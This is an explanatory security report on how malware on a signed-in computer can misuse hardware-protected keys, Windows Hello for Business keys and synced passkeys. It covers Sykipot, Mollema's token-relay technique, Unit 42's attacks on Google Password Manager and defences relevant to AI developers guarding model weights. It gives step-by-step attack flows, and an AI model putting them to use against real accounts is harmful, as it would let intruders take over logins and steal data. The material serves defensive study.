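# Protecting signing keys and model weights against endpoint takeover and social engineering

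## What a hardware-protected key does and does not protect

A hardware-protected key is a private cryptographic key stored in a chip or token that signs data on request but does not release the key. An intruder who copies every file on the computer therefore does not get the key. The chip may be in a smart card, in a USB security key, or on the computer's circuit board as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which most modern PCs have. Companies use these keys to log their staff in and to sign the software they publish.

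To use the key, though, the owner's computer must be able to request signatures from the chip. In an endpoint takeover, an attacker runs programs or controls the screen and keyboard inside the user's signed-in session, so they can send the chip the same requests. How much the attacker gains depends on what the chip requires before it signs.

### Signing with a key pair

Public-key signing uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check a signature but cannot make one. To sign a message *m* of any length, the owner reduces it to a short fingerprint, the hash *H(m)*, and computes the signature *s* from the hash and the private key. The checker combines *s* with the public key and checks that the result is *H(m)*.

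RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, works even with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the hash 4, the owner raises 4 to the 7th power (16,384), divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The checker raises 16 to the 3rd power (4,096), divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a useful time.

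Because the data is hashed before signing, a signing chip typically receives a few dozen bytes and returns a signature. It cannot check which login, program or payment those bytes represent, and this limitation matters in almost every case of misuse.

### One login, step by step

Before the first login, the user's device creates a key pair for one site, and the site stores the public key with the user's account. The World Wide Web Consortium's *Web Authentication* (2026) specifies the rest of the sequence. It is the standard behind passkeys (key pairs that replace passwords) and security keys.

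1. The server sends a challenge, a number it has not used before. The US standards agency NIST, in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, asks for at least 64 bits, so that a recorded answer to an old challenge is worthless.
2. The browser combines the challenge with the address of the site, hashes the result, and passes the hash and the site's name to the device.
3. The device finds the key for that name and unlocks it, after a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint if the rules call for one.
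4. The key signs. The signed answer, or assertion, covers the hash from step 2, a hash of the site's name, and some flags that record which checks the user passed.
5. The server looks up the public key, verifies the signature and confirms that the challenge was its own.
6. The server issues a session token, usually a cookie, which the browser attaches to every later request.

*Auditing FIDO2 authentication for Windows Sign-in* (LijuV, a Microsoft engineer, 2026) traces a sign-in with a FIDO2 security key through a Windows computer's event log. The request to the key contained a 32-byte hash and the name of Microsoft's login site. The key's response included one flag showing that someone had interacted with the key and another showing that the PIN was correct. Neither flag identifies the program that made the request.

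After step 6, the session no longer uses the key. The server identifies the user by the token alone until the token expires or the server revokes it.

### The key, the PIN, one signature and the session

An attacker may want any of four things from this sequence, and the hardware protects some much better than others. The FIDO Alliance (2022), the industry association behind the security-key specifications, makes similar distinctions in its security analysis. It separates attacks that need to succeed only once to let the attacker impersonate the user without the user's device, attacks that need the device for each impersonation, and attacks on sessions the user has already opened.

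Hardware protects a key against copying. NIST calls a key non-exportable only if separate hardware or an isolated processor holds it and the main processor can neither read the key nor reprogram the hardware to release it. Passkeys that sync between devices don't meet this definition because syncing copies the key. Laboratory attacks on the hardware remain possible, and NIST lists one that extracts a key by measuring a device's power consumption. Many devices also include a rising counter in each assertion, so a server can flag a possible copy when the count fails to advance. The counter doesn't detect malware that uses the genuine chip, because the count still rises normally.

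The device's PIN never goes to the server, so a fraudster who tricks a user into revealing it still needs the device. A thief who has the device but not the PIN is unlikely to guess it, because NIST allows at most ten wrong attempts in a row. That gives the thief a one-in-a-thousand chance against a random four-digit PIN. Malware on the user's computer is a greater threat because it can reach the device and may also see the PIN as the user types it.

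Hardware offers weaker protection against an attacker who needs only one signature. The FIDO Alliance assumes that the user's computer and its programs act as "trustworthy agents of the user", and concedes that only very limited guarantees hold if they do not. A malicious program in the browser's place can use any of the user's keys, subject to any touch or PIN check the device enforces.

A device that signs whatever an authorised caller submits is called a signing oracle. An attacker who controls the caller can get anything signed, as if they held the key. The term also applies to systems other than login devices. For example, a company may keep its software-signing key in a well-guarded hardware module and let a build server submit programs for signature. Whoever controls the build server can then have malware signed in the company's name, even though the module is working as designed.

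The hardware does not protect the session. An attacker who steals the session token after step 6 needs neither the key nor the PIN, and NIST warns that the damage can be similar to that from defeating the login.

Non-exportable keys still offer some protection when an attacker takes over the endpoint. As the FIDO Alliance notes, a user may regain full control of the keys by removing the malicious software, whereas the owner of a copied key has to replace it everywhere. Removing the software does not invalidate signatures the attacker already has, and a stolen session may well remain valid afterward.

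### Presence, verification and three unlocking rules

W3C distinguishes two checks that a device can make before it signs. A test of user presence establishes that someone acted at the device, typically by touching it. User verification is meant to establish that the right person acted, by a PIN, a fingerprint or a face, but the device cannot tell apart two people who know the same PIN. W3C defines consent separately, and its definition includes reading and understanding the prompt. A touch or a PIN can indicate consent, but it cannot show that the user understood what the key was about to sign.

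How often the device repeats its checks matters as much as which checks it makes. Some systems require the PIN once and keep the key unlocked for the rest of the session. Others require the PIN or a touch for each signature.

Suppose malware runs on a computer from nine in the morning until five. The user unlocks the key at nine if the rule requires it, makes real signatures at ten, one and four, and leaves the token plugged in all day. The chip takes one second per signature. The figures are illustrative and exclude the user's own three signatures.

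| Unlocking rule | Signatures the malware can obtain | What it must trick the user into doing |
|---|---|---|
| PIN once per session | About 28,800 | Nothing |
| PIN for every signature, typed on the computer | About 25,200 | Nothing |
| PIN for every signature, typed on the token itself | One per extra PIN entry | Entering the PIN again |
| Touch for every signature | One per extra touch | Touching again |

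Requiring the PIN every time, on the computer's own keyboard, only delays the attacker until the user next types it, because malware can record the PIN and supply it from then on. The FIDO Alliance describes this replay and recommends an input that malware cannot bypass, such as a fingerprint sensor or a trusted PIN screen. It also describes how malware can weaken a strict PIN rule on devices that skip the PIN if they checked it recently. The malware may request that an earlier check remain valid for a very long time. The device should therefore record in the signed response that it relied on an earlier check, and the server should reject the response unless it had allowed that.

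With a touch rule, malware can't get a signature unless the user touches the key. It can get that touch by sending its own request just before a real one. The user touches the key, nothing seems to happen, and the user touches it again. If this works all three times the user signs in a day, the malware gets three signatures instead of the 28,800 possible without the touch rule, and the signing log shows six where the user remembers three. Malware that also displays false prompts may get a few more, but each prompt makes the user more likely to become suspicious.

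Touching the key adds what NIST calls authentication intent, an explicit response by the user to each login request. The requirement is meant to counter threats such as malware on the user's computer. NIST accepts either a button press or re-entry of the PIN as proof of intent, but the two are not equally secure against malware that logs keystrokes, as the table shows. In its list of threats, NIST leans towards the button, recommending hardware that requires "physical action by the claimant" when the computer is compromised. A face scan alone does not count as proof of intent, because a camera can capture a user's face while they are doing something else.

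One signature is enough to open a login session or put a trusted publisher's name on a malicious program. Requiring a touch limits how many signatures the device makes, but does not control what it signs. The remedy is a display the computer cannot alter, on which the user reads what the key is about to sign. The FIDO Alliance calls this transaction confirmation and presents it as a protection against compromised user devices. It is optional, however, and the oldest of the alliance's security-key protocols does not support it. It also fails if an attacker can cover the display with false text, or if the user approves without reading.

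### Phishing resistance and its limit

Security policies often require "phishing-resistant" login, a term with a narrower meaning than it may suggest. NIST defines it as the ability of a login protocol to keep secrets and valid responses from an impostor site without relying on the user's vigilance. A six-digit code doesn't qualify, because a user can type it into a fake page that forwards it to the real one. A security key qualifies because the browser gives the device the address of the site the user is visiting. If that is a look-alike address, the device either finds no key for it or finds one that doesn't work at the genuine site.

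The definition covers an impostor site visited from an uncompromised computer, but malware on the user's own machine can attack a login to the genuine site. W3C makes the browser and the device jointly responsible for tying a key to its site, and the browser supplies the site's name. Malware that takes the browser's place can therefore supply the genuine name, along with a challenge that the genuine server has just sent to the attacker's computer. The server receives a valid signature over a fresh challenge and the right name, so it logs the attacker in.

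Channel binding, which NIST considers the more secure of its two methods of phishing resistance, doesn't obviously help either. The key signs data unique to one encrypted connection, but the attacker controls the computer at the user's end of that connection. One of NIST's examples of channel binding is the Common Access Card, the US Department of Defense's identity card. Malware was hijacking that card more than a decade ago.

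### Sykipot, 2012

Sykipot was a malware family that attackers had been sending mainly to US targets since about 2007. In January 2012 the security company AlienVault described a new variant in *Sykipot variant hijacks DOD and Windows smart cards* (now published under AT&T Cybersecurity's name). The Department of Defense widely used smart cards with PINs, and *New Sykipot Variant Targets Defense Sector Smart Card Credentials* (Rashid, 2012) reports that a number of high-security companies did too.

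The attack began with an emailed PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had not yet fixed in its software. The malware it installed recorded keystrokes, including the card's PIN when the user typed it. It also listed the certificates on the computer, including the card's, which Windows registers when the user inserts the card. The attackers could then send another module, written for whichever protected system they wanted to enter, that logged in with the certificate and the stolen PIN while the private key stayed on the card.

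The attackers could use the card only while it was in the reader, according to AlienVault's Jaime Blasco in SC Magazine's *DoD ID cards under attack*. This limited them to the hours when the user was at work. AT&T Cybersecurity points out that this also helped hide the illicit logins, because they happened during the same hours as the real ones.

The evidence shows what the malware could do, but not how often it was used successfully. AlienVault analyzed samples of a variant apparently compiled in March 2011, dozens of them from the preceding year, but did not identify any victims or count logins. The technique was probably not unique to Sykipot, since AlienVault noted that the security firm Mandiant had described something similar in 2011 as a "smart card proxy". A few months later, Chong (2012) separately examined the malware's internals in *Detailed Analysis Of Sykipot (Smartcard Proxy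 Variant)*.

Sykipot needed its victim to type a PIN and insert a card, and each requirement suggests a defence. A reader with its own keypad keeps the PIN away from the keystroke logger, although the malware could still use a card that stays unlocked after a correct PIN. Removing the card ends that access. AlienVault concluded that real two-factor login needs a physical component that is "not accessible digitally", which is in effect an argument for requiring the user to touch the device.

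Neither defence works for a key that is built into the computer and stays unlocked. The user can't remove a TPM when they step away, and an attacker can use an unlocked key without capturing a PIN. In 2026, *Borrowing Windows Hello keys for authentication and persistence* demonstrated this on Windows by having a TPM-held key sign from a user's session without a PIN prompt or administrator rights.

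### What AI developers hold

For a company that builds AI systems, the same attack can reach three kinds of asset. The first is the key behind its code-signing certificate, which ties the publisher's name to the programs it releases. Users install AI applications on computers that hold their documents and passwords, and the operating system relies on the signature to tell the real application from a fake. With this key, each stolen signature can cover only one malicious program, so the unlocking rule directly limits the harm. The company can have the certificate revoked, but it must then re-sign its own software.

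Staff credentials give access to source code, cloud accounts, customer data and the support tools that can reset other people's logins. The number of signatures an attacker obtains matters much less for these credentials, because the first signature gives the attacker a logged-in session, which may be enough to register their own key.

A chip can guard the credential that unlocks the storage for model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. But unlike a hardware-protected key, the weights have to leave their storage and be loaded into the memory of many machines whenever the model runs. An attacker who copies them through one compromised login can keep the copy after the company has removed the malware, closed the session and replaced every key.

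## Windows Hello for Business: using a victim's key without a PIN prompt

Windows Hello for Business lets a company's staff log in with a PIN, fingerprint or face instead of a password. The PIN, fingerprint or face unlocks a private key. According to Mollema's *Windows Hello abuse*, each user has a separate key on each computer. Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, checks the signatures made with these keys. One login can then give access to the user's email, files and the other applications the company has connected to Entra ID.

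In August 2026, security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema published *Borrowing Windows Hello keys for authentication and persistence*. He showed how an attacker with a few minutes in a victim's signed-in session can gain months of access from a different computer, even though the key never leaves the victim's chip.

### How the key stays unlocked

On most modern PCs, the TPM stores the key and requires an internal PIN before it signs. The user's PIN decrypts a small record that contains this internal PIN. In their DEF CON 32 slides, *Abusing Windows Hello Without a Severed Hand*, Coburn and Mollema rate this arrangement as robust because the TPM slows repeated guessing. They say that on a computer without a TPM, an attacker can crack a numeric PIN of fewer than eight digits in seconds.

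Obtaining the internal PIN requires SYSTEM rights, the highest level of privilege in normal Windows use, but Mollema didn't need the PIN. He requested a signature through the Windows Hello service, as legitimate programs do, and the service authorised it using cached data, without prompting the user. He isn't sure why no prompt appears. Microsoft's documentation mentions a "ticket", and he leaves how tickets work to later research.

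Windows caches an earlier unlock because single sign-on would otherwise require users to unlock the key for every application. One such application, the Remote Desktop client, requests signatures from the key and runs with the user's ordinary rights.

Malware doesn't need administrator rights either, because the key belongs to the user, and a malicious program the user starts runs as that user. *Guard Me If You Can* (2026), a separate slide deck on Windows logins, similarly notes that the TPM protects the keys involved but that they remain accessible.

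### Why the key works from another device

The attacker's main target is a Primary Refresh Token, a long-lived credential that Entra ID issues to a user on a particular device. Mollema, in *Phishing for Primary Refresh Tokens and Windows Hello keys*, calls it the most powerful of Entra ID's tokens, since it can sign the user in to any connected application or website. A Windows computer normally obtains one in four steps:

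1. Entra ID sends the computer a nonce, which serves as the challenge.
2. The user's Windows Hello key signs a short statement that includes the nonce.
3. A second key, which belongs to the computer, signs the whole request and so identifies the device.
4. Entra ID returns the token, along with a session key that it has encrypted for that device. Synacktiv's *WHFB and Entra ID* explains that the device uses the session key to prove that it is the token's rightful holder.

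The two signatures can come from different computers. Mollema originally assumed they couldn't, but later found that Entra ID allows this to support Remote Desktop, which lets someone work on one computer from another. When an employee on laptop A connects to office computer B and opens a browser there, she expects to be logged in on B too, so B needs its own Primary Refresh Token. Her key can't leave laptop A, so A signs the statement and B signs the request with its own device key. Entra ID accepts the combination and issues the token to B.

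An attacker can put their own computer in B's place. They need a device identity that Entra ID recognises and one signature from the victim's key.

Before Microsoft added the nonce, the statement contained only a time range, which the program requesting the signature could choose. Coburn and Mollema found that Entra ID accepted signatures valid for ten years. Microsoft patched this in July 2023 and began enforcing the nonce on its servers in May 2024. A signature now works for five minutes, which is still ample time for an attacker to send it to another computer. Coburn and Mollema list the TPM and Windows' virtualisation-based security among the protections that don't prevent this.

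### From five minutes to ninety days

The more direct route uses the Remote Desktop design. Malware in the victim's session signs the statement with the key and sends the result to the attacker's computer. The attacker has five minutes to exchange it for a Primary Refresh Token, and can then extend the access by renewing the token. Mollema reports that the token is valid for 90 days, while Synacktiv reports 14 days, with a renewal every four hours while the device is in use.

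For this route, the attacker must already have a device registered with Entra ID. Registering one takes credentials and usually multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires two kinds of evidence, such as a PIN and a device. An attacker could once use an existing device's Primary Refresh Token to register another device, but after Mollema reported this, Microsoft changed registration to require a token that isn't tied to any device.

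Mollema's newer technique produces such a token by using the Windows Hello key as a passkey. Windows supports this for browsers without single sign-on and for private browsing. Entra ID's login page supplies a challenge, the key signs it, and the login succeeds without device information.

The challenge was valid for five minutes, and Entra ID did not tie it to a session, user or tenant (one organisation's own area of Entra ID). Mollema could therefore request a challenge on the attacker's computer, have the victim's computer sign it, and complete the login on the attacker's computer. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote nearly all of the passkey software, but Mollema had to reverse-engineer the format of an account identifier himself.

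From that login, the attacker can build up longer-lasting access:

| Step | Needed from the victim's computer | What the attacker gains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in with the key as a passkey | One signature, used within five minutes | A login with no device identity | Until the session expires or someone revokes it |
| Register a new device | Nothing more | A device identity in the company's directory | Until someone removes the device |
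| Request a Primary Refresh Token | Nothing more | Logins to connected applications | 90 days, renewable |
| Add a passkey or Windows Hello key | Nothing more, if the login is recent enough | A credential of the attacker's own | Until someone removes the credential |

The attacker needs the victim's computer only for the first row. Sykipot's operators lost the use of a smart card when its owner removed it from the reader, but here the attacker's new device keeps working even if the owner shuts down the laptop or the company erases it. The extra time matters to an AI developer if the intruder wants model weights, because copying a large file slowly enough to stay under an egress limit (a cap on how much data may leave the network) could take weeks.

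Attackers already use the later steps on a large scale. Help Net Security's *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* (2026) describes a campaign that registered 468 devices under 326 user identities in November. The security company Huntress, which discovered the campaign, traced it to device-code phishing, in which the victim enters the attacker's login code on a genuine Microsoft page. A script then used the resulting tokens to register a device and obtain a Primary Refresh Token. The campaign shows that attackers can convert a brief login into a lasting token in practice, but it doesn't show that anyone has used a victim's Windows Hello key outside a demonstration.

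The fake devices in that campaign all reported the Windows version that ROADtools, Mollema's open-source toolkit for testing Entra ID, sets by default. State-linked groups have also used the toolkit. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a 2025 case in which one such group registered a rogue device with Entra ID, apparently with a ROADtools component.

### Why the login counted as phishing-resistant

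Companies control logins to Entra ID through Conditional Access policies, which can require a particular login method, device or location. Mollema's login satisfied policies that require phishing-resistant authentication, because it used the victim's own key to sign a current challenge for the real site. Phishing-resistant authentication protects against impostor sites, and this attack didn't use one.

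Requiring user verification wouldn't necessarily have stopped Mollema's attack. A program on the victim's computer built the whole assertion, including the flags that a security key would set itself, and the TPM signed it. The program could therefore falsely indicate that the user had passed a check. Coburn and Mollema had faked user presence in an earlier attack on passkeys for other websites.

Entra ID also treated the signature as fresh MFA, which allowed the attacker to add new credentials. The user had unlocked the key, but perhaps hours earlier and for a different purpose.

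Microsoft's *Windows Hello for Business and macOS Platform SSO as standalone MFA factors* (2026) describes a later change that will let Windows Hello for Business satisfy more checks by itself where Microsoft supports it. Before the change, some checks after the initial login could require a separate passkey or other method. These include step-up prompts, which ask for additional proof before a sensitive action, and periodic requests to log in again. The change is due to roll out between early October and late November 2026.

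The change helps companies move away from weaker login methods. But it may also remove an obstacle for an attacker who can use the victim's Windows Hello key but not their other credentials. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra ID is removing an extra MFA hurdle* (2026) warns that users may fail a check on a device that doesn't have their key. An attacker with malware on the device that holds the key can get around this restriction by sending the challenge to that device.

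### Limits of the attack and Microsoft's response

The attacker must run a program in the victim's live session, so stealing a laptop that is switched off isn't enough. An attacker with ordinary user rights is also limited in which keys they can use. Windows Hello can hold passkeys for other websites and keys for products such as Okta FastPass, but only SYSTEM can read the files containing the information needed to use the website passkeys.

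Mollema says Microsoft fixed most of the flaws he found in Windows Hello for Business but left this technique alone, since it is "more or less a consequence of how WHFB works". That is fair for the Remote Desktop route, because the feature depends on one computer's key logging the user in on another. It is less convincing for the unbound challenge, because Microsoft controls the server that issues it and could tie it to a session without giving up Remote Desktop.

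Microsoft doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Mollema's post. Its closest statement was a response to *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks* (Grafnetter, 2026), a study by a researcher at the security company SpecterOps that also examined Entra ID's challenges. According to *Pass-the-Passkey Bypasses MFA Without Breaking FIDO2*, Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had applied mitigations for relayed passkey assertions and still recommended phishing-resistant login. When SpecterOps commented on 10 August, it had not retested Entra ID's handling of challenges since June. *New passkey attacks explained*, a blog post from the login product vendor HYPR, described the lack of session binding as still unfixed. It is therefore unclear whether Microsoft's mitigations affect Mollema's technique.

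### Requiring a fresh check for each signature

The most direct defence is to require a new action from the user each time the key is used. That action has to take place on hardware that malware can't control, which rules out a PIN typed on the computer's keyboard.

Coburn and Mollema recommend a physical security key. Even if the key requires a touch, malware may trick the user into touching it one extra time. That is enough for the first row of the table, so a company also needs controls on what the login can do next.

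In their slides, they also recommend Windows Hello's Enhanced Sign-in Security, which moves some of the login process into an isolated part of Windows. But elsewhere they list it among the measures that don't stop an attacker from using a borrowed signature on another device. The isolation may make the internal PINs harder to steal, but Mollema's program doesn't need to steal them.

### Binding the challenge to a session

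A login server can require that each challenge be used only once and only in the browser session that received it. Grafnetter points out that the passkey standard leaves these checks to the server, and SpecterOps says GitHub ties its challenges to session cookies. With both checks in place, an attacker can't reuse an old signature or take one from the victim's login and submit it in another session.

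Session binding alone wouldn't stop Mollema's attack. The attacker can start a login on their own computer, have the victim's key sign the challenge from that session, and return the answer to the same session, so the session always matches. Binding the challenge to the victim's username doesn't help either, because the attacker can enter that username when starting the login.

Requiring proof that the login comes from the computer that holds the key would stop the attack. For Primary Refresh Tokens, this requirement would conflict with Remote Desktop. Passkey logins from private browsing windows would also need a way to identify the device, which they currently lack.

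### Restricting access to managed devices

A company can require every login to come from a device it recognises. This stops the first login in Mollema's passkey route from reaching any application the rule covers, because that login carries no device identity. But the attacker may still be able to register a device, and Help Net Security notes that the resulting Primary Refresh Token can satisfy a policy that admits any registered device.

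Coburn and Mollema recommend requiring device compliance, which means that management software must also confirm that a device meets the company's security rules. A newly registered fake device won't automatically pass, but Mollema cautions that attackers can usually find ways around strict device policies too. Compliance checks also offer little protection when malware runs on the victim's own laptop, because that laptop is a genuine managed device. An AI developer would therefore need to require further approval for sensitive actions involving model weights and release systems, even from a compliant computer.

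The rules also have to be switched on. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* says around a quarter of the customers Huntress has seen paying for Conditional Access had not set it up.

### Making new credentials harder to add

If the attacker can't register a device or add a key, their access ends with the original session. Huntress advises companies to limit who may register devices, cap the number per user, and require MFA for registration. The MFA requirement is the weakest of the three against an attacker using the victim's Windows Hello key, because Entra ID counts the key's signature as MFA. Requiring a separate security key that needs a touch is safer.

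In July 2026, Microsoft began applying companies' rules for registering credentials to Windows Hello setup, which had previously required only MFA (Microsoft, *Conditional Access policies now apply to Windows Hello for Business*, 2026). A company can now require the user to present a security key or connect from a trusted location during setup. Companies without such rules get no additional protection, and a location rule could fail if the attacker sends the registration through the victim's computer.

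A company can also require attestation, which is proof of the type of device that holds a new passkey. Mollema's tool then can't register a software passkey, but an attacker could buy a genuine security key and register that instead. Microsoft (2026) doesn't yet support attestation for its Entra passkeys on Windows, which users can create on personal and shared computers if company policy permits. These passkeys became available by default in 2026 under profiles that allow unattested, device-bound keys, so a company that wants to prevent them has to block them explicitly.

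Restrictions like these also address attacks that don't involve malware. *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* (Jadhav, 2026) describes attackers who used false setup requests to trick users into authorising access, then registered their own login methods.

### Detecting the login and removing the access

Mollema suggests an alert for any login that uses Windows Hello for Business but carries no device identity. Such logins should be fairly rare in normal use, though private browsing and browsers without single sign-on can also produce them. The alert catches the passkey route but misses the Remote Desktop route, where the attacker supplies another device's identity. Coburn and Mollema therefore also recommend watching for new devices that use an existing Windows Hello key.

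New devices are common in any large company. Elastic's *Entra ID Unusual Cloud Device Registration*, a guide to investigating alerts about new devices, warns that automated setup tools can produce similar activity and recommends checking each device against the company's inventory. In the November campaign, the fake devices had no hardware identifiers and reported a version of Windows that Microsoft stopped supporting in 2021. Attackers can change these details once defenders start looking for them. Even with these clues, Microsoft Defender raised an incident for only 25 of the 47 victims whose organisations had connected it to Huntress.

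An alert may also arrive after the attacker has added new credentials, so the response has to cover every row of the table. Huntress found that "a password reset alone doesn't remove the access; the device has to be deleted". The company must also revoke the user's sessions and tokens and remove any passkeys or Windows Hello keys the user didn't add. It should isolate the original computer before taking these steps, because malware left there could request another signature and restart the attack.

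## Passkeys and security keys on an infected computer

A Windows Hello key stays on one computer. Many people instead use synced passkeys, which a password manager copies between their devices so that a phone and a laptop can log in to the same account. These passkeys can't be confined to one device's chip, so the password manager has to protect them another way. On desktop computers, Google Password Manager does the signing on Google's servers and uses the chip to control which computers may request a signature.

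Two research projects tested such protections in 2026. Unit 42's *Pass the Passkey* covers Google Password Manager in Chrome on Windows computers with a TPM. Grafnetter's SpecterOps paper, cited earlier on Entra ID's challenges, covers how Windows handles passkeys and security keys in general. Most of the attacks start with malware running with ordinary user rights on the target computer. The attacks are demonstrations, and neither team identifies a victim.

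### How Google signs with a synced passkey

When someone uses a synced passkey in desktop Chrome, a Google service called the cloud authenticator produces the signature. Google has published little about how it works. Unit 42's *Google Cloud Authenticator* reconstructs this from Chrome's source code, behaviour and network traffic.

Before the first use of a passkey on a computer, Chrome enrols the computer with the cloud authenticator. It creates two key pairs in the TPM and sends the authenticator the public keys:

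- The identity key shows that a request comes from an enrolled computer. It signs without asking the user for anything.
- The user-verification key shows that the right person approved the request. Windows lets it sign only after the user enters a PIN or passes a fingerprint or face check.

These two keys only sign requests to the cloud authenticator, which uses the passkeys on the computer's behalf. Neither key can log in to a website.

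A 32-byte master key called the Security Domain Secret encrypts the private key of every synced passkey in the user's Google account, and it is too long for anyone to guess. Each enrolled computer stores the encrypted passkeys and an encrypted copy of the Security Domain Secret. Only the cloud authenticator can decrypt that copy, using a separate key that it keeps for each computer, so malware that copies all these files still can't read the passkeys.

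A login then takes five steps:

1. The website sends Chrome a challenge.
2. Chrome opens an encrypted connection to the cloud authenticator and prepares a request containing the challenge, the encrypted passkey and the encrypted Security Domain Secret.
3. The TPM signs the request. Chrome uses the user-verification key if the website requires or prefers user verification, and the identity key if the website discourages it.
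4. The cloud authenticator checks the TPM's signature, decrypts the secret and then the passkey, and signs the challenge.
5. Chrome passes the finished assertion to the website.

The TPM's signature in step 3 also covers a hash unique to that encrypted connection, so nobody can record the signature and reuse it on another connection.

In step 4, the cloud authenticator sets the user-verification flag only if the user-verification key signed the request. According to Unit 42, it sets the user-presence flag every time. With Google's synced passkeys, the user-presence flag therefore doesn't show that anyone was at the computer.

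The cloud authenticator is in effect a signing oracle. Malware can't read the passkeys, but if it can get the TPM to sign a request, it can have the authenticator sign a login with one of them.

### The website that ignored the verification flag

Unit 42 calls its simplest attack Pass-ta-key. The attacker starts a login on their own computer, receives the website's challenge and opens their own connection to the cloud authenticator. Malware on the victim's computer then has the TPM sign the attacker's request with the identity key. Chrome stores this key on disk in a form that only that TPM can use, but any program running as the user can load it into the TPM and request a signature, as Chrome does. The victim sees no prompt.

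The cloud authenticator returns a valid assertion with the user-verification flag unset, and the website has to decide whether to accept it. GitHub rejected the login. eBay's request to the browser required user verification, but eBay didn't check the flag in the response, so Unit 42 was able to log in. eBay now checks it. Unit 42 found the same mistake on other websites and reported it to them without naming them publicly. Websites that only prefer user verification are also vulnerable, because they accept logins without it.

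Unit 42 was surprised that the cloud authenticator signs a request made with the identity key when the website requires verification. Refusing might not help much, because the authenticator learns of the website's requirement from the computer making the request, and malware could misstate it. Unless Google requires the user-verification key for every login, the website has to check the flag. The flag is reliable evidence here because the cloud authenticator sets it, whereas in Mollema's Windows Hello demonstration a program on the victim's computer set it.

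Grafnetter cites a 2020 study by Schürmann and Breitmoser that found the same mistake at Microsoft and Nextcloud, whose login pages requested user verification without confirming that it had happened. Checking an assertion takes 25 steps under the passkey standard, and Grafnetter found that even Microsoft, which helped write the standard, had skipped some.

In this attack, the attacker needs the victim's computer for every new login, because only its TPM can sign with the identity key. Removing the malware stops further logins but doesn't undo earlier ones.

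### Re-enrolment that accepted any verification key

To get into a website that does check the flag, the attacker needs a signature from the user-verification key, and Windows won't let that key sign without the user. Unit 42's second attack, Silver Pass-ta-key, replaces the key.

The malware first makes Chrome enrol the computer again, which it can do by deleting the file where Chrome keeps its enrolment data. The next time the user logs in with a passkey, Chrome asks for their Google Password Manager recovery PIN and begins a new enrolment. Chrome waits until the passkey login after that to create a new user-verification key, because creating it during enrolment would bring up a Windows Hello prompt right after the PIN prompt, and two PIN requests in a row could confuse the user. Until then, the cloud authenticator lists the user-verification key as pending.

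During this gap, the attacker generates a key pair on their own computer and submits the public key as the victim's user-verification key. The cloud authenticator accepts this key because it doesn't require attestation that the key came from secure hardware. From then on, it treats any request signed with the matching private key as if the victim had just entered a PIN or passed a fingerprint check.

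The attacker can now log in to every website where the victim uses a Google-synced passkey, including those that check the flag, even when the victim's computer is switched off. Chrome normally sends a short-lived access token for the victim's Google account with each request, so the attacker presumably also needs a way to keep renewing that token. The attacker loses access when the victim unregisters the computer or enrols it again.

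Unit 42 recommends that password managers require attestation for new device keys and further proof of identity before re-enrolling a computer. It doesn't report that Google has made either change. Attestation would block a key generated in software but may not be enough by itself. Malware could record the recovery PIN as the user types it, and an attacker who also controls the Google account might then enrol their own genuine computer.

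The victim gets one warning, an unexpected request for the recovery PIN. Chrome asks for this PIN when enrolling a computer or recovering an account, not during ordinary logins, so an unexpected request may mean that something has tampered with the enrolment. Few users are likely to know this, but a company's monitoring software can help by flagging any program other than Chrome that changes or deletes the enrolment file.

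### A master secret in the browser's memory

The third attack, Golden Pass-ta-key, steals the Security Domain Secret. Google told Unit 42 that the cloud authenticator's "primary function is to make it difficult to steal passkey private data", so this attack defeats the authenticator's purpose more directly than the other two do.

Chrome downloads the secret from Google's recovery service, in a form it can read, whenever a computer joins or rejoins the account. Unit 42 first noticed the secret in plain text in one of Chrome's diagnostic logs. Google removed it from the log after Unit 42 reported the problem, but Chrome still holds it briefly in memory. Malware can force a new enrolment, wait for the user to enter the recovery PIN, and copy the secret from memory.

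Unit 42 suspects that Google wanted a single recovery process for all platforms. Phones need the secret to decrypt their passkeys because Google Password Manager doesn't use the cloud authenticator there. Desktop computers don't need the secret, and the cloud authenticator has a mechanism for recovering it without exposing it to the computer, but Chrome doesn't use that mechanism.

Once the attacker has the secret and the encrypted passkeys, they can decrypt the private keys, sign challenges and set the user-verification flag without the victim's computer or Google's cloud authenticator. Unit 42 demonstrated this by logging in to an account at a cryptocurrency exchange.

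When Unit 42 published its findings in August 2026, Google had no way to rotate or revoke the Security Domain Secret. RSA, which sells competing login products, also reports that the secret can't be rotated and remains exposed in memory. Re-enrolling the computer therefore doesn't repair the damage. The user has to remove each affected passkey from its website, because a stolen private key is useless once the website has deleted the matching public key.

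The replacements should be keys that Google doesn't sync. Unit 42 warns that the stolen secret can also decrypt future passkeys, because Google encrypts them with the same master key. The attacker would still need to get the new encrypted records from one of the user's devices or the account's synced data.

Malware can also copy passkeys from password managers other than Google's if it finds an unencrypted export file that the user forgot to delete. Grafnetter points out that KeePassXC can export passkeys to unencrypted files, though the program warns users of the danger. Bitwarden's default export is also unencrypted, and the version that includes passkeys stores them in readable form.

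Synced passkeys also increase the number of computers an AI developer has to worry about. If an engineer saves a work passkey in a personal Google account, malware on the engineer's home computer may be able to steal it, and the company has no monitoring software there. The company can delete the passkey from its own systems, but it has to learn of the theft first.

### Relaying a login to the victim's computer

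Passkeys in a TPM and security keys aren't vulnerable to this kind of copying. Grafnetter therefore looked for ways to get the user to approve a login that the attacker had started. Any Windows program can request a passkey signature, although the feature is mainly for browsers. The relay works as follows:

1. The attacker opens a website's login page on their own computer and receives a challenge.
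2. They send the challenge to malware on the victim's computer.
3. The malware asks Windows to have the victim's key sign it, and supplies the genuine website's name as a browser would.
4. Windows shows its standard prompt, and the victim approves it with a PIN, fingerprint, face scan or touch, depending on the key.
5. The malware sends the assertion to the attacker, who completes the login.

The attack also works if the victim's passkey is on a phone. Windows shows a QR code, and the victim scans it with the phone and approves the login.

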